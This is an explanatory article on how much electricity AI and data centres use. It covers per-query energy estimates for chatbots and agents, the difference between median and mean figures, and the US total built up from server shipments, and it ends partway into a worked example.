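# How much of the world's electricity AI uses, and why local and global assessments differ

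## Electricity, data centres and AI: the quantities and terms

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Email, online banking, video streaming and maps run in data centres, and so does most artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use large numbers of specialised chips there to develop systems such as ChatGPT and to answer the people who use them. As AI has spread, its electricity use has become a subject of public debate, with concerns about the climate, household bills and whether power grids can meet demand.

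The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That is about 1.5% of the electricity generated worldwide, as calculated in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). In Ireland the share was 23%, according to the country's Central Statistics Office (CSO). The two shares are consistent because Ireland uses only about a thousandth of the world's electricity, so its data centres add little to the world total.

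### What a data centre contains

Servers, the computers that process and store data, use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, so cooling is the other large use, with a share that ranges from about 7% to over 30%. Lighting and offices use a small amount. Batteries and backup generators are kept for power cuts and rarely run.

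Cooling's share varies with the kind of data centre. It is 7% in efficient hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft operate, and 30% in less efficient enterprise data centres, which businesses and institutions run for their own use. Owners of a third kind, colocation data centres, lease space to customers who bring their own computers.

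An ordinary server relies on general-purpose processors. An AI server also has accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs) that carry out many calculations in parallel. Even in an AI data centre, less than half of the power goes to the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. The whole site therefore uses more than twice as much electricity as the chips alone. An estimate's measurement boundary is the set of things it counts, such as chips, whole servers, idle machines, cooling and manufacture. Different boundaries alone can make two estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

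### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount used over a period, or power multiplied by time, and is usually measured in watt-hours for electricity. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for two hours uses 2,000 watt-hours, or 2 kilowatt-hours. In the sequence kilo, mega, giga and tera, each prefix is a thousand times the one before. The power of a large data centre is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and a country's yearly electricity use is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh).

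A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt drawn continuously for a year comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 8.76 TWh. Conversely, 485 TWh in a year is an average draw of about 55 GW, and the 7,663 GWh that Irish data centres used in 2025 is an average of about 0.87 GW.

Annual energy is the right quantity for questions about fuel or emissions, but it doesn't show how demand varies over time, which matters to a grid operator who has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. The load of the servers in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A factory with a steady load and a data centre with these swings could use the same number of gigawatt-hours in a year but place very different demands on the local grid.

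### Capacity, load factor and power usage effectiveness

Developers usually describe a new data centre by its capacity, the most power it can draw. Its average draw can be much lower. Suppose a data centre has computing equipment rated at 80 MW, and cooling, power supply and lighting rated at another 20 MW. If the computing equipment draws 40 MW on average over a year and everything else draws 10 MW, the data centre has a capacity of 100 MW but an average draw of 50 MW.

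| Quantity | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 100 MW | 80 MW + 20 MW |
| Average draw | 50 MW | 40 MW + 10 MW |
| Load factor | 50% | 50 MW ÷ 100 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 438 GWh | 50 MW × 8,760 hours |
| Computing equipment's part | 350 GWh | 40 MW × 8,760 hours |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.25 | 438 GWh ÷ 350 GWh |

The load factor is average draw divided by capacity. For the world's data centres in 2025 the IEA puts it at 48%, so the invented facility is fairly typical. (The IEA's own tables call this ratio the "capacity factor" and keep "load factor" for average demand divided by peak demand. If the invented facility never drew more than 65 MW, its load factor in that other sense would be 77%.)

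Capacity has more than one meaning. Operators fill a data centre with servers gradually, and they often secure a larger grid connection than they need at first. If a planning document lists a 150 MW connection for the invented facility, multiplying that figure by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 1,314 GWh, three times what the facility uses annually.

One reason why load factors stay well below 100% is that servers are not always busy, though a server with nothing to do still draws power. The IEA's model treats the average power of a server as

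average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

where utilisation is the fraction of its computing resources in active use. Take a server that draws 1,000 watts at its maximum and 200 watts when idle. At 50% utilisation it averages 600 watts. At 25% it averages 400 watts, so half the work takes two-thirds of the electricity. An estimate that scales electricity in simple proportion to computing work will go wrong here, and the error grows as utilisation falls.

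Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no electricity went to cooling or other overheads. The IEA's averages for 2025 are 1.13 for hyperscale sites, 1.89 for enterprise sites and 1.38 for all data centres together. The overall average roughly agrees with the breakdown by equipment, in which servers, storage and networking use about 70% of the total, giving a PUE of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43.

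Despite its name, PUE does not measure how well the computers use their electricity. If the invented facility replaced its servers with better ones that did the same work on 30 MW, and everything else still used 10 MW, its total draw would fall by a fifth. But its PUE would rise from 1.25 to 1.33, which would look like a loss of efficiency.

The IEA builds its world total from these same quantities. It starts with server shipments, estimates how many servers are installed and how heavily they are used, and multiplies by PUE. Most totals for data centres and AI come from models like this rather than from meters. Ireland's figure comes from meters, but the CSO first had to identify which customers were data centres, using name searches, industry reports and a check of the heaviest users.

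### Three meanings of "AI energy use"

When people refer to AI's electricity use, they can mean at least three different quantities. The largest is the electricity used by all data centres. Most of it isn't used directly for AI, since it also powers the email, banking and streaming that data centres handled long before chatbots.

The IEA defines AI-focused data centres as sites with large numbers of accelerator-equipped servers for training and running AI models. These sites used about 155 TWh of electricity in 2025, roughly a third of the total for all data centres.

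No one meters the electricity used by all AI workloads, wherever they run, though that is probably the figure most people want. A bank may run a fraud-detection model on ordinary servers in its own building, and phones, cars and robots run some models on their own chips. A count of AI-focused data centres misses these uses. It also includes some work that is not AI, because accelerators are useful for scientific simulation and other heavy computing. Our World in Data uses the 155 TWh to put AI at about 0.5% of the world's electricity, while noting that AI and non-AI sites cannot always be clearly separated. That is a reasonable approximation, but the total alone gives no good way to tell whether the AI use it misses is larger than the non-AI use it includes.

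None of these totals includes the electricity used by people's own laptops and phones. The IEA's data centre figures also exclude the factories that make the chips and the networks that connect users to data centres.

### Training and inference

AI models use electricity at two stages, training and inference. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data, until the model performs its task well. During inference, the finished model calculates a response to a question or document that someone sends.

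Training a model takes far more computation than a single use of it, known as inference, but happens much less often. By Ostrovsky's figures, a recent training run for one of the most capable language models takes around 10²⁶ calculations, and a single chatbot response takes around 10¹⁴. One training run therefore takes as many calculations as about a trillion responses.

Whether training or inference uses more electricity overall depends on how much people use the models. The IEA says the balance has already shifted decisively to inference. Our World in Data considers this likely, citing Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4, a large model xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres.

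That comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only one final training run of one model. Ostrovsky points out that companies use many times as much computing for experiments and for models that they never release. Final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. If xAI is similar, the research behind a model like Grok 4 took more than 1.2 TWh. This is still under 1% of the AI-focused total, but many companies do such research, and they rarely publish how much electricity it uses. The claim that inference dominates is therefore an estimate, though the best one currently available.

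### Electricity, energy and carbon

A percentage also depends on its denominator. The 1.5% figure for data centres is their 485 TWh divided by the 31,800 TWh of electricity that the world generated in 2025. Power stations use some of that electricity themselves, and more is lost in the wires. World consumption was therefore lower, at 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, and data centres accounted for 1.7% of it.

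Electricity is only about a fifth of the world's primary energy, which is the energy in all fuels and other sources before conversion, including petrol for cars and gas for heating. Our World in Data puts AI at 0.1% to 0.2% of primary energy. Dividing 155 TWh by the world's 177,000 TWh gives slightly less than 0.1%, but the share depends on how primary energy is counted. The IEA assumes that a nuclear reactor turns 33% of its heat into electricity and that a hydroelectric dam is 100% efficient, so it counts a kilowatt-hour from a reactor as about three kilowatt-hours of primary energy and a kilowatt-hour from a dam as one.

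For carbon dioxide, the numerator also depends on location, because some grids emit more per kilowatt-hour than others. The invented facility uses 438 GWh a year wherever it stands. That causes about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 22,000 tonnes on a mostly nuclear and renewable grid that emits 50 grams. Ostrovsky cites an IEA finding that data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from all sources, including cars, boilers and cement works. The IEA also projects that data centres will account for about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. The two percentages do not show a doubling, because they have different denominators.

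### Effects that add up and effects that depend on place

Some effects of data centres, including electricity use and carbon dioxide emissions, are additive, meaning that it makes sense to sum them across places. Two facilities that each use 438 GWh use 876 GWh together, whether they are neighbours or on different continents. The amount of carbon dioxide a facility causes depends on its grid, but a tonne warms the climate by the same amount wherever it is emitted.

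Other effects are place-dependent, which means that their size, and sometimes their direction, depends on local conditions. Electricity prices are one example. If the invented facility joins a grid with little spare capacity, the utility may have to build new power stations and lines, which can raise prices for everyone connected to it. If the facility joins a grid with surplus capacity, it helps pay for existing equipment, which can lower prices. The IEA describes both outcomes. The facility adds the same 438 GWh to the world total in either place, so the effect on prices can't be determined from that total.

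## The energy of one chatbot query, multiplied by a billion users

A bottom-up estimate of AI's electricity use multiplies the number of units, such as chatbot queries, by the energy each one uses. But AI companies have published very little about the energy their products use, and the usual figure for one chatbot query fell by a factor of ten between 2023 and 2025.

### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

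The older figure, 3 watt-hours (Wh) per query, comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023). De Vries took Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search and multiplied it by ten, because the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. The chairman was comparing financial cost, not energy use, and the search figure was already fourteen years old.

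Two other calculations gave similar results. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers and answered 195 million requests a day. If each server draws its full 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, that comes to 2.9 Wh per request. BLOOM, a freely available language model, used 914 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to answer 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each.

De Vries also considered a scenario in which Google used a chatbot in every search. SemiAnalysis had estimated that this would take 512,821 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, they would use 29.2 TWh a year, about as much electricity as Ireland uses. De Vries repeated the comparison in a Scientific American interview, *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*.

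The Irish comparison rests on a server count that implies 8.9 Wh per search, about three times the 3 Wh figure. Google handled up to 9 billion searches a day, which at 3 Wh each would use 9.9 TWh a year. De Vries called the scenario a worst case and thought it unlikely, because Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, could not supply so many servers quickly and they would cost about $100 billion. The IEA now estimates that replacing all conventional web searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. That limit seems high enough, since 9 billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each would use about 1 TWh a year.

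The newer figure of 0.3 Wh comes from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025), which starts from the model and the chip:

1. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. A typical answer is at most about 500 tokens long.
2. Each token takes about two calculations for every parameter that the model activates. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, activates perhaps 100 billion, so an answer takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10¹⁴, calculations.
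3. An Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion calculations a second at its peak, which would be enough to finish in a tenth of a second. In practice chips answering queries manage perhaps 10% of their peak, so the answer takes one second of a chip's time.
4. Including its share of the server and the building, each chip accounts for up to 1,500 watts, and on average for about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh.

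The least certain inputs are the number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published, and the third step's assumption that chips run at 10% of their peak. Epoch AI checked the 10% against market prices. If H100s ran at their peak, renting the chips to produce a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, would cost 22 cents. Companies selling access to the model charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak. If they made a profit, the percentage was higher. Other plausible assumptions give results from 0.1 Wh to 4 Wh per query.

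Most of the difference between 3 Wh and 0.3 Wh comes from the assumed length of a query. SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) of output, which is far longer than most chatbot answers. It also assumed an older chip and a larger model, and de Vries assumed servers running at full power. BLOOM's result was high because its servers had few requests and processed them one at a time, whereas commercial services process many together.

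A query with a long input can still use a lot of energy. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for a query that includes a 10,000-token document, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned in passing in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison 2025). He did not explain how the figure was calculated, what it included, or whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

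### What Google counted

Two months later, Google published a measurement from the machines that serve its users. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

The researchers first identified every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that sort and route prompts. They then recorded how much power the machines running each model drew and how long each machine was working or idle. From these measurements they calculated the total energy and divided it by the number of prompts. The total has four parts.

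| Component | Energy per prompt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | The AI chips while they serve prompts |
| Host computers | 0.06 Wh | Ordinary processors and memory that run the accelerators |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | Spare machines ready for surges and breakdowns |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 Wh | Cooling and losses in power conversion |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

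Accelerators account for 58% of the total energy. The energy they use per prompt depends heavily on how busy they are, because a chip that handles many prompts at once spreads its power over all of them. The host computers use another quarter of the total, which many benchmark studies omit because they measure only the accelerators.

Unlike a benchmark, a public service needs spare machines, so Google counts the electricity that computers reserved for Gemini use while idle. The overhead is small because Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09. It adds 9% to the 0.22 Wh used by the other three components, which gives the last 0.02 Wh.

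Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, for comparison with benchmark studies. It covers only active accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Across all of Google's data centres, active accelerators use 0.14 Wh per prompt. About 0.04 Wh of the gap between 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh therefore comes from the choice of sites, and the other 0.10 Wh from the choice of components.

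Even the wider boundary excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device, and it treats the energy used by the network inside the data centre as negligible. The figure also covers only text prompts, not images or video.

### Comparing like with like

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database released in late 2026, contains 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use, drawn from 13 sources. Its 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 Wh to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100.

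For each estimate, Bahi recorded the task and which of five things the source had counted: accelerators, host computers, idle machines, facility overhead and the manufacture of the hardware. He then converted the estimates to a common boundary of accelerators, host computers and facility overhead. If a source had counted only accelerators, he multiplied its figure by 1.72, the ratio of Google's 0.24 Wh figure to its accelerator component. If a source had counted whole servers but no overhead, he multiplied by 1.13, a typical PUE. He did not adjust the other estimates.

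The factor of 1.72 is slightly too high for this purpose, because Google's 0.24 Wh includes idle machines, which the common boundary leaves out. Without them, the ratio would be nearer 1.6. The difference matters little, because Bahi applied the factor to only three estimates. His central value for a short chat answer, 0.34 Wh, stayed the same with every conversion factor he tried and with no conversion.

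A larger problem is that no fixed multiplier can correct for how busy the machines were. Multiplying Google's narrow 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of Google's measured 0.24 Wh, because the narrow figure comes from unusually efficient sites. Benchmarks run on fully loaded machines will therefore give figures that are too low, even after conversion.

Five of the 33 estimates describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a generic large commercial service. They range from 0.24 Wh to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. Comparing similar models doing similar work accounts for most of this narrowing, since the boundary conversion changed only 22 of the 132 usable estimates in the database. The highest of the 33 estimates is de Vries's, and the lowest is for an open model with only 8 billion parameters.

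The agreement between the five figures is encouraging, but only Google's is a measurement. Altman's has no published method, and the other three are calculations like Epoch AI's. When Bahi added estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the spread grew to a factor of four. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2025), also concluded that estimates had converged on about 0.3 Wh for a typical text query. For a short answer from a mainstream chatbot of 2025, 0.3 Wh is probably right to within about a factor of two.

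### Reasoning, video and agents

A short chat answer is one of the less energy-intensive tasks people now give a language model. TokWatt lists central values for the energy use of 19 tasks, from classifying a piece of text to a programmer's full day of work with AI agents.

| Task | Central value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 0.0023 | 0.0011–0.0034 | 1 |
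| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| One task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| Programmer's day with agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees. The extra tokens raise its energy use to about 14 times that of a short chat answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind this figure come from one study, by Jegham and colleagues, which also supplies 91 of the 134 estimates in the whole database. They inferred electricity use from the speed of commercial models and assumptions about the hardware, rather than measuring it.

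The value for video is even less certain. It is the middle of three estimates, which range from 4.3 Wh to 944 Wh. All three are for open models, and no company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video generator.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code, running it and fixing errors. At each step the model has to take in the record of everything so far, so one instruction from a user can require it to process millions of tokens.

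TokWatt's values for agents come from the logs of two people. One of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, published his results in August 2026, and they also appear in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. In eight weeks, Hausfather gave agents 1,138 prompts, and they processed 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million per prompt. He estimated that this used between 70 and 330 kWh of electricity. At 0.3 Wh per prompt, it would have used about 0.3 kWh.

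Dividing Hausfather's 70 to 330 kWh by 1,138 prompts gives 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, which is TokWatt's range for one agent task. The 70 to 330 kWh range therefore reflects uncertainty about the electricity use of one person's prompts, not differences between people. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tokens that an agent rereads at each step. The system can save energy by storing and reusing earlier calculations, but no company has disclosed how much. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% for the energy of rereading text, relative to reading new text.

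The second log belongs to Simon Couch, who estimated 39 Wh per million reread tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He derived these numbers from Epoch AI's work on chatbots, so they are not independent evidence. The two estimates in TokWatt's central value for a single coding session are 41 Wh and 600 Wh, a factor of about 15 apart.

The axis on the IEA's chart of energy per agent query ends at 60 Wh, well below TokWatt's figure of 150 Wh. The two may measure different things, since a "query" could be smaller than a whole task. We can be fairly confident that agents use at least a hundred times as much electricity as short chat answers, but 150 Wh is only a rough guide.

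### Scaling to a billion users

A simple rule connects a person's daily use with the load on power stations. If N people each use E watt-hours a day, together they use N × E watt-hours in 24 hours, and their average power is N × E ÷ 24 watts. For a billion people this gives

average power in gigawatts = E ÷ 24

and

electricity in a year in terawatt-hours = 0.365 × E

Every 24 Wh per person per day therefore adds one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bahi uses the rule to work out several illustrative days, including the second and third of these:

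| Daily use per person | Energy per person | Average power for a billion people | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 14 MW | 0.12 TWh |
| 20 short answers, 3 reasoning answers, 1 long document, 2 images, 1 agent task | 176 Wh | 7.3 GW | 64 TWh |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,507 Wh | 63 GW | 550 TWh |

The first row matches the billion ChatGPT messages a day that OpenAI reported in December 2024. Dividing 0.34 GWh by 24 hours gives an average draw of 0.014 GW, or 14 MW. One data centre with an average draw of 50 MW could handle three times that many messages.

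In the mixed day, the 20 short answers use 6.8 Wh, the three reasoning answers 14 Wh, the document 2.9 Wh and the two images 2.4 Wh. The single agent task uses 150 Wh, or 85% of the total. Without it, the billion people would draw 1.1 GW instead of 7.3 GW. Using the low and high ends of TokWatt's ranges, the full mixed day would draw between 2.9 GW and 18.5 GW.

If a billion people used agents as on the third day, they would need more electricity in a year than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025. That many people cannot have been using agents this way, because there were not enough data centres to serve them. The example shows that electricity demand depends far more on how many people use agents, and how often, than on how many people chat. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI.

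All three examples hold the energy per task constant, although efficiency has been improving fast.

### Why a median gives the wrong total

The total energy for any set of queries is their number multiplied by their mean energy. Using the median instead, which is the middle value when the queries are ordered by energy use, can give the wrong total. For example, if nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, together they use 7.7 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh, and multiplying it by ten gives only 3 Wh.

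Google's 0.24 Wh is also an unusual median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and used the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If the model that uses the most energy per prompt used twice as much, Google's total would rise but the published figure would stay at 0.24 Wh.

A median like this can also drop suddenly if the median prompt shifts to a lighter model. Google reports that its figure fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024. Some of that fall may come from prompts moving to lighter models rather than from the same model becoming more efficient. The earlier value also suggests that de Vries's estimate of 3 Wh was not necessarily too high for the chatbots of 2023.

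Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts, or on models with little traffic, would pull the mean away from the energy a typical user's prompt uses. That makes sense for telling users about a typical prompt, but calculating a total requires the mean. Google could publish the mean without measuring anything more, because its method already includes collecting the total energy and the number of prompts for each model.

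Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated how much the median and mean energy per request might differ. They simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four hypothetical models based on the published designs of large open ones. The median simulated request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as much. The 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for 58% of the electricity, and the top 1% accounted for 23%.

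They then modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students. In their scenario for current use, staff and students send 17.2 million messages a year. Software agents turn these into 19.4 million calls to a model, because one message can trigger several calls. The university's AI use consumes 17.3 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1.

Multiplying the median by the number of messages gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, less than a third of the modelled total. Multiplying the mean by the number of calls gives 15.4 megawatt-hours, or 89%. In a scenario for 2030 with many more agents, the second method gives only 39% of the total, because calls use more energy than those used to calculate the original mean. An accurate estimate therefore requires an up-to-date mean for the actual mix of work.

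The general point about means and medians is arithmetic, but the factor of 2.7 is much less certain. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of tasks because no provider publishes one. Their median is close to the figures from Google and OpenAI, and to the median of 0.31 Wh in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues. This agreement supports the middle of Garland and Heneghan's distribution, but it does not test the heavy requests at the top, which determine the mean.

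Using 0.797 Wh per message instead of 0.34 Wh raises the average power for a billion daily messages from 14 MW to 33 MW. This more than doubles the estimate, but both figures are tiny compared with AI's total electricity use.

### What the chat total leaves out

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If each of them sent 20 short messages a day, the total would be 20 billion, far more than the billion a day that OpenAI has reported. At 0.34 Wh each, those messages would use 2.5 TWh a year, or 1.6% of the 155 TWh. Every user would have to send about 1,250 messages a day to use the full 155 TWh.

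The 155 TWh figure only approximates AI's use, but no plausible error in it could explain a 60-fold gap. The gap exists mainly because chat messages are a small part of what these data centres do.

One omission from this calculation is the energy used for training and research. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, a billion users sending 20 messages a day would use 4.4 TWh a year, still under 3% of the total. Development may still use a lot of energy overall, because only part of that energy is attributed to free messages.

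Agents and video could account for more of the gap. At TokWatt's figure of 150 Wh per task, 300 million agent tasks a day would use 16 TWh a year, over six times as much as the chat messages of a billion people. Much of this use is in business, where software can call a model automatically, for example to complete a line of code or search a company's documents. A count of chatbot messages leaves out these calls. In Garland and Heneghan's scenario for 2030, agents use about 78% of the university's AI electricity and ordinary conversation about 20%.

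The estimate also leaves out older kinds of AI, which companies use to recommend videos, rank search results, choose advertisements and filter spam. Each calculation uses little electricity, but there are a great many of them. According to de Vries, AI accounted for 10% to 15% of the 18.3 TWh Google used in 2021, or about 1.8 to 2.7 TWh. So the year before ChatGPT appeared, one company's AI already used about as much electricity as a billion people would by sending 20 chat messages a day.

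Finally, idle machines make up 10% of Google's figure, but Bahi found that only one of 132 estimates fully counted them. Their share may be higher at companies with less steady traffic or with new data centres still filling up.

Public data do not show how much electricity each of these uses consumes, so most of any total that included them would be a guess. Multiplying queries by users gives far too low an estimate of AI's total electricity use, but it is a good way to test claims about chatbots. For instance, it shows that ordinary text chat could not by itself have driven the growth in AI's electricity use.

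### What companies have published

In the sources Bahi reviewed, only three companies had published their own figure for a single query, and one of those figures did not cover energy.

| Company | What it published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Measured median for a Gemini text prompt, with components and method | The mean, and figures for images, video and agents |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh for an "average" query | Method, boundary and kind of average |
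| Mistral AI | 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer | Energy |

Business customers get little more information. Google Cloud gives customers an estimate of emissions from using Gemini through its cloud services, but breaks the figures down by service, not by user or query. Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the software's AI assistant, according to Garland and Heneghan.

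Large companies report their total electricity use, but the figures have gaps. The IEA estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, but it had to estimate the figure for Amazon's data centres from data on water. Each company's total also covers all of its services, so it does not show how much electricity went to AI.

De Vries suggested in 2023 that regulators might require companies to disclose the environmental impact of AI. *Misinformation by omission*, a 2025 paper by Luccioni and co-authors, also argued for more openness. The history of the 3 Wh figure supports the case for disclosure. The figure came from a remark about costs and a 2009 search statistic, and it became a standard reference because nobody outside the companies had a better one. Voluntary disclosure has since improved the figures for text chat, but companies choose what to release. They have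 released least about agents and video, where a single task can use hundreds of times as much electricity as a text query.

Companies also have reasons to object to disclosing energy data. It could give competitors clues about a model's size or how efficiently a company runs it, and Epoch AI acknowledges that trade secrets may make disclosure difficult. Comparisons between products can mislead as well. A weak model that gives short answers will use little energy per query but may take several attempts to do what a better model does in one.

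The second objection is mostly an argument for fuller disclosure. Garland and Heneghan propose that every published figure should specify the task, the length of the input and output, the model and hardware, how busy the machines were, what the measurement included, and whether the value is a mean or a median. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh came with almost none of these details. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, but this documentation is not necessarily public.

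Annual totals would reveal fewer trade secrets than figures for a single model. If each large company published how much electricity all its AI services used in a year, divided between development, chat, agents and other work, competitors would learn little about any one model. Researchers could compare these totals directly with the 155 TWh figure for AI-focused data centres, which they cannot do with a median for one text prompt.

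## The United States total, built up from server shipments

Counting servers captures much of the electricity use that a query-based estimate misses, because a server uses electricity whether it is answering a chat message, running an agent, training a model or waiting for work. Companies rarely publish how many servers they run, but market research firms track how many the manufacturers ship.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, used server shipments to estimate the electricity use of all US data centres. Congress had called for the estimate in the Energy Act of 2020. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) put the total at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 20 GW.

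### From shipments to electricity

Berkeley Lab gets most of its shipment data from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. Until 2016, manufacturers shipped about 3 million servers a year to the United States. By 2022 the number was over 6.5 million. The lab sorts ordinary servers by how many processors they contain, and AI servers by how many accelerators.

Next they estimate how many servers are still running by adding up the last few years' shipments, assuming that every server lasts for an average service life and then retires. The assumed life was 4.4 years until 2019 and rose to 5.7 years by 2023, because owners were keeping their servers longer. By this count, the US stock grew from 14 million servers in 2014 to 21 million at the end of 2020, including 1.6 million AI servers.

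The third step is to estimate how much power each server draws. A specification sheet gives a server's rated power, the most that all its components could draw at once, but servers rarely, if ever, reach it. In tests, servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips drew about three-quarters of their rated 10.2 kilowatts on average while training models. Commercial servers do less demanding work than these tests, so Shehabi and colleagues assumed that an active AI server draws 70% of its rating. They set idle power at 20% of the rating, close to a measured 18%. They also assumed that training servers are active 80% of the time and inference servers 40%.

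Ordinary servers use much less power. A typical two-processor model from 2023 draws 600 watts at maximum and 36% of that when idle. Its utilisation ranges from under 20% in a company's own server room to nearly 50% in a hyperscale data centre.

The researchers use a simpler method for storage and network equipment. They convert the terabytes of storage shipped into a number of drives, then multiply by about 7 watts for a hard disk or 11 watts for a flash drive. For networks, they count the ports on each switch and add 700 watts for each special switch that links AI servers.

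The last step is to add cooling and other overheads using PUE. The researchers divided the servers among nine types of site, from network closets to hyperscale data centres, and simulated nine cooling systems using weather records from 965 stations across the country. The national average PUE fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, mainly because companies moved their computing into larger, more efficient buildings.

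The simulations assume that cooling systems work as designed, which they rarely do. Air conditioners in the same room sometimes work against each other, with some adding moisture to the air while others remove it. But the simulations also use efficiency data from older studies, and cooling has improved since. Shehabi and colleagues treated the two errors as roughly cancelling out.

In symbols, with L as the service life in years, the whole method is

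installed units = total shipments over the last L years

average power = active power × active time + idle power × (1 − active time)

electricity in a year = sum of (installed units × average power) × 8,760 hours × PUE

where active time is a fraction of the year. Berkeley Lab applies a separate PUE to each type of site and adds up the results.

Of the 176 TWh that US data centers used in 2023, servers took nearly 100 TWh and storage 16 TWh. Cooling and other overheads took 30% of the total, and network equipment took the small remainder. The total had been stable at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Between 2017 and 2023, the electricity used by accelerated AI servers rose from less than 2 TWh to more than 40 TWh, while that used by ordinary servers rose from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh. AI servers therefore accounted for more than half of the growth in server electricity.

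### A worked example

If a country receives 100,000 AI servers and a million ordinary servers every year, and each server lasts five years, then 500,000 AI servers and 5 million ordinary ones are running at any time.

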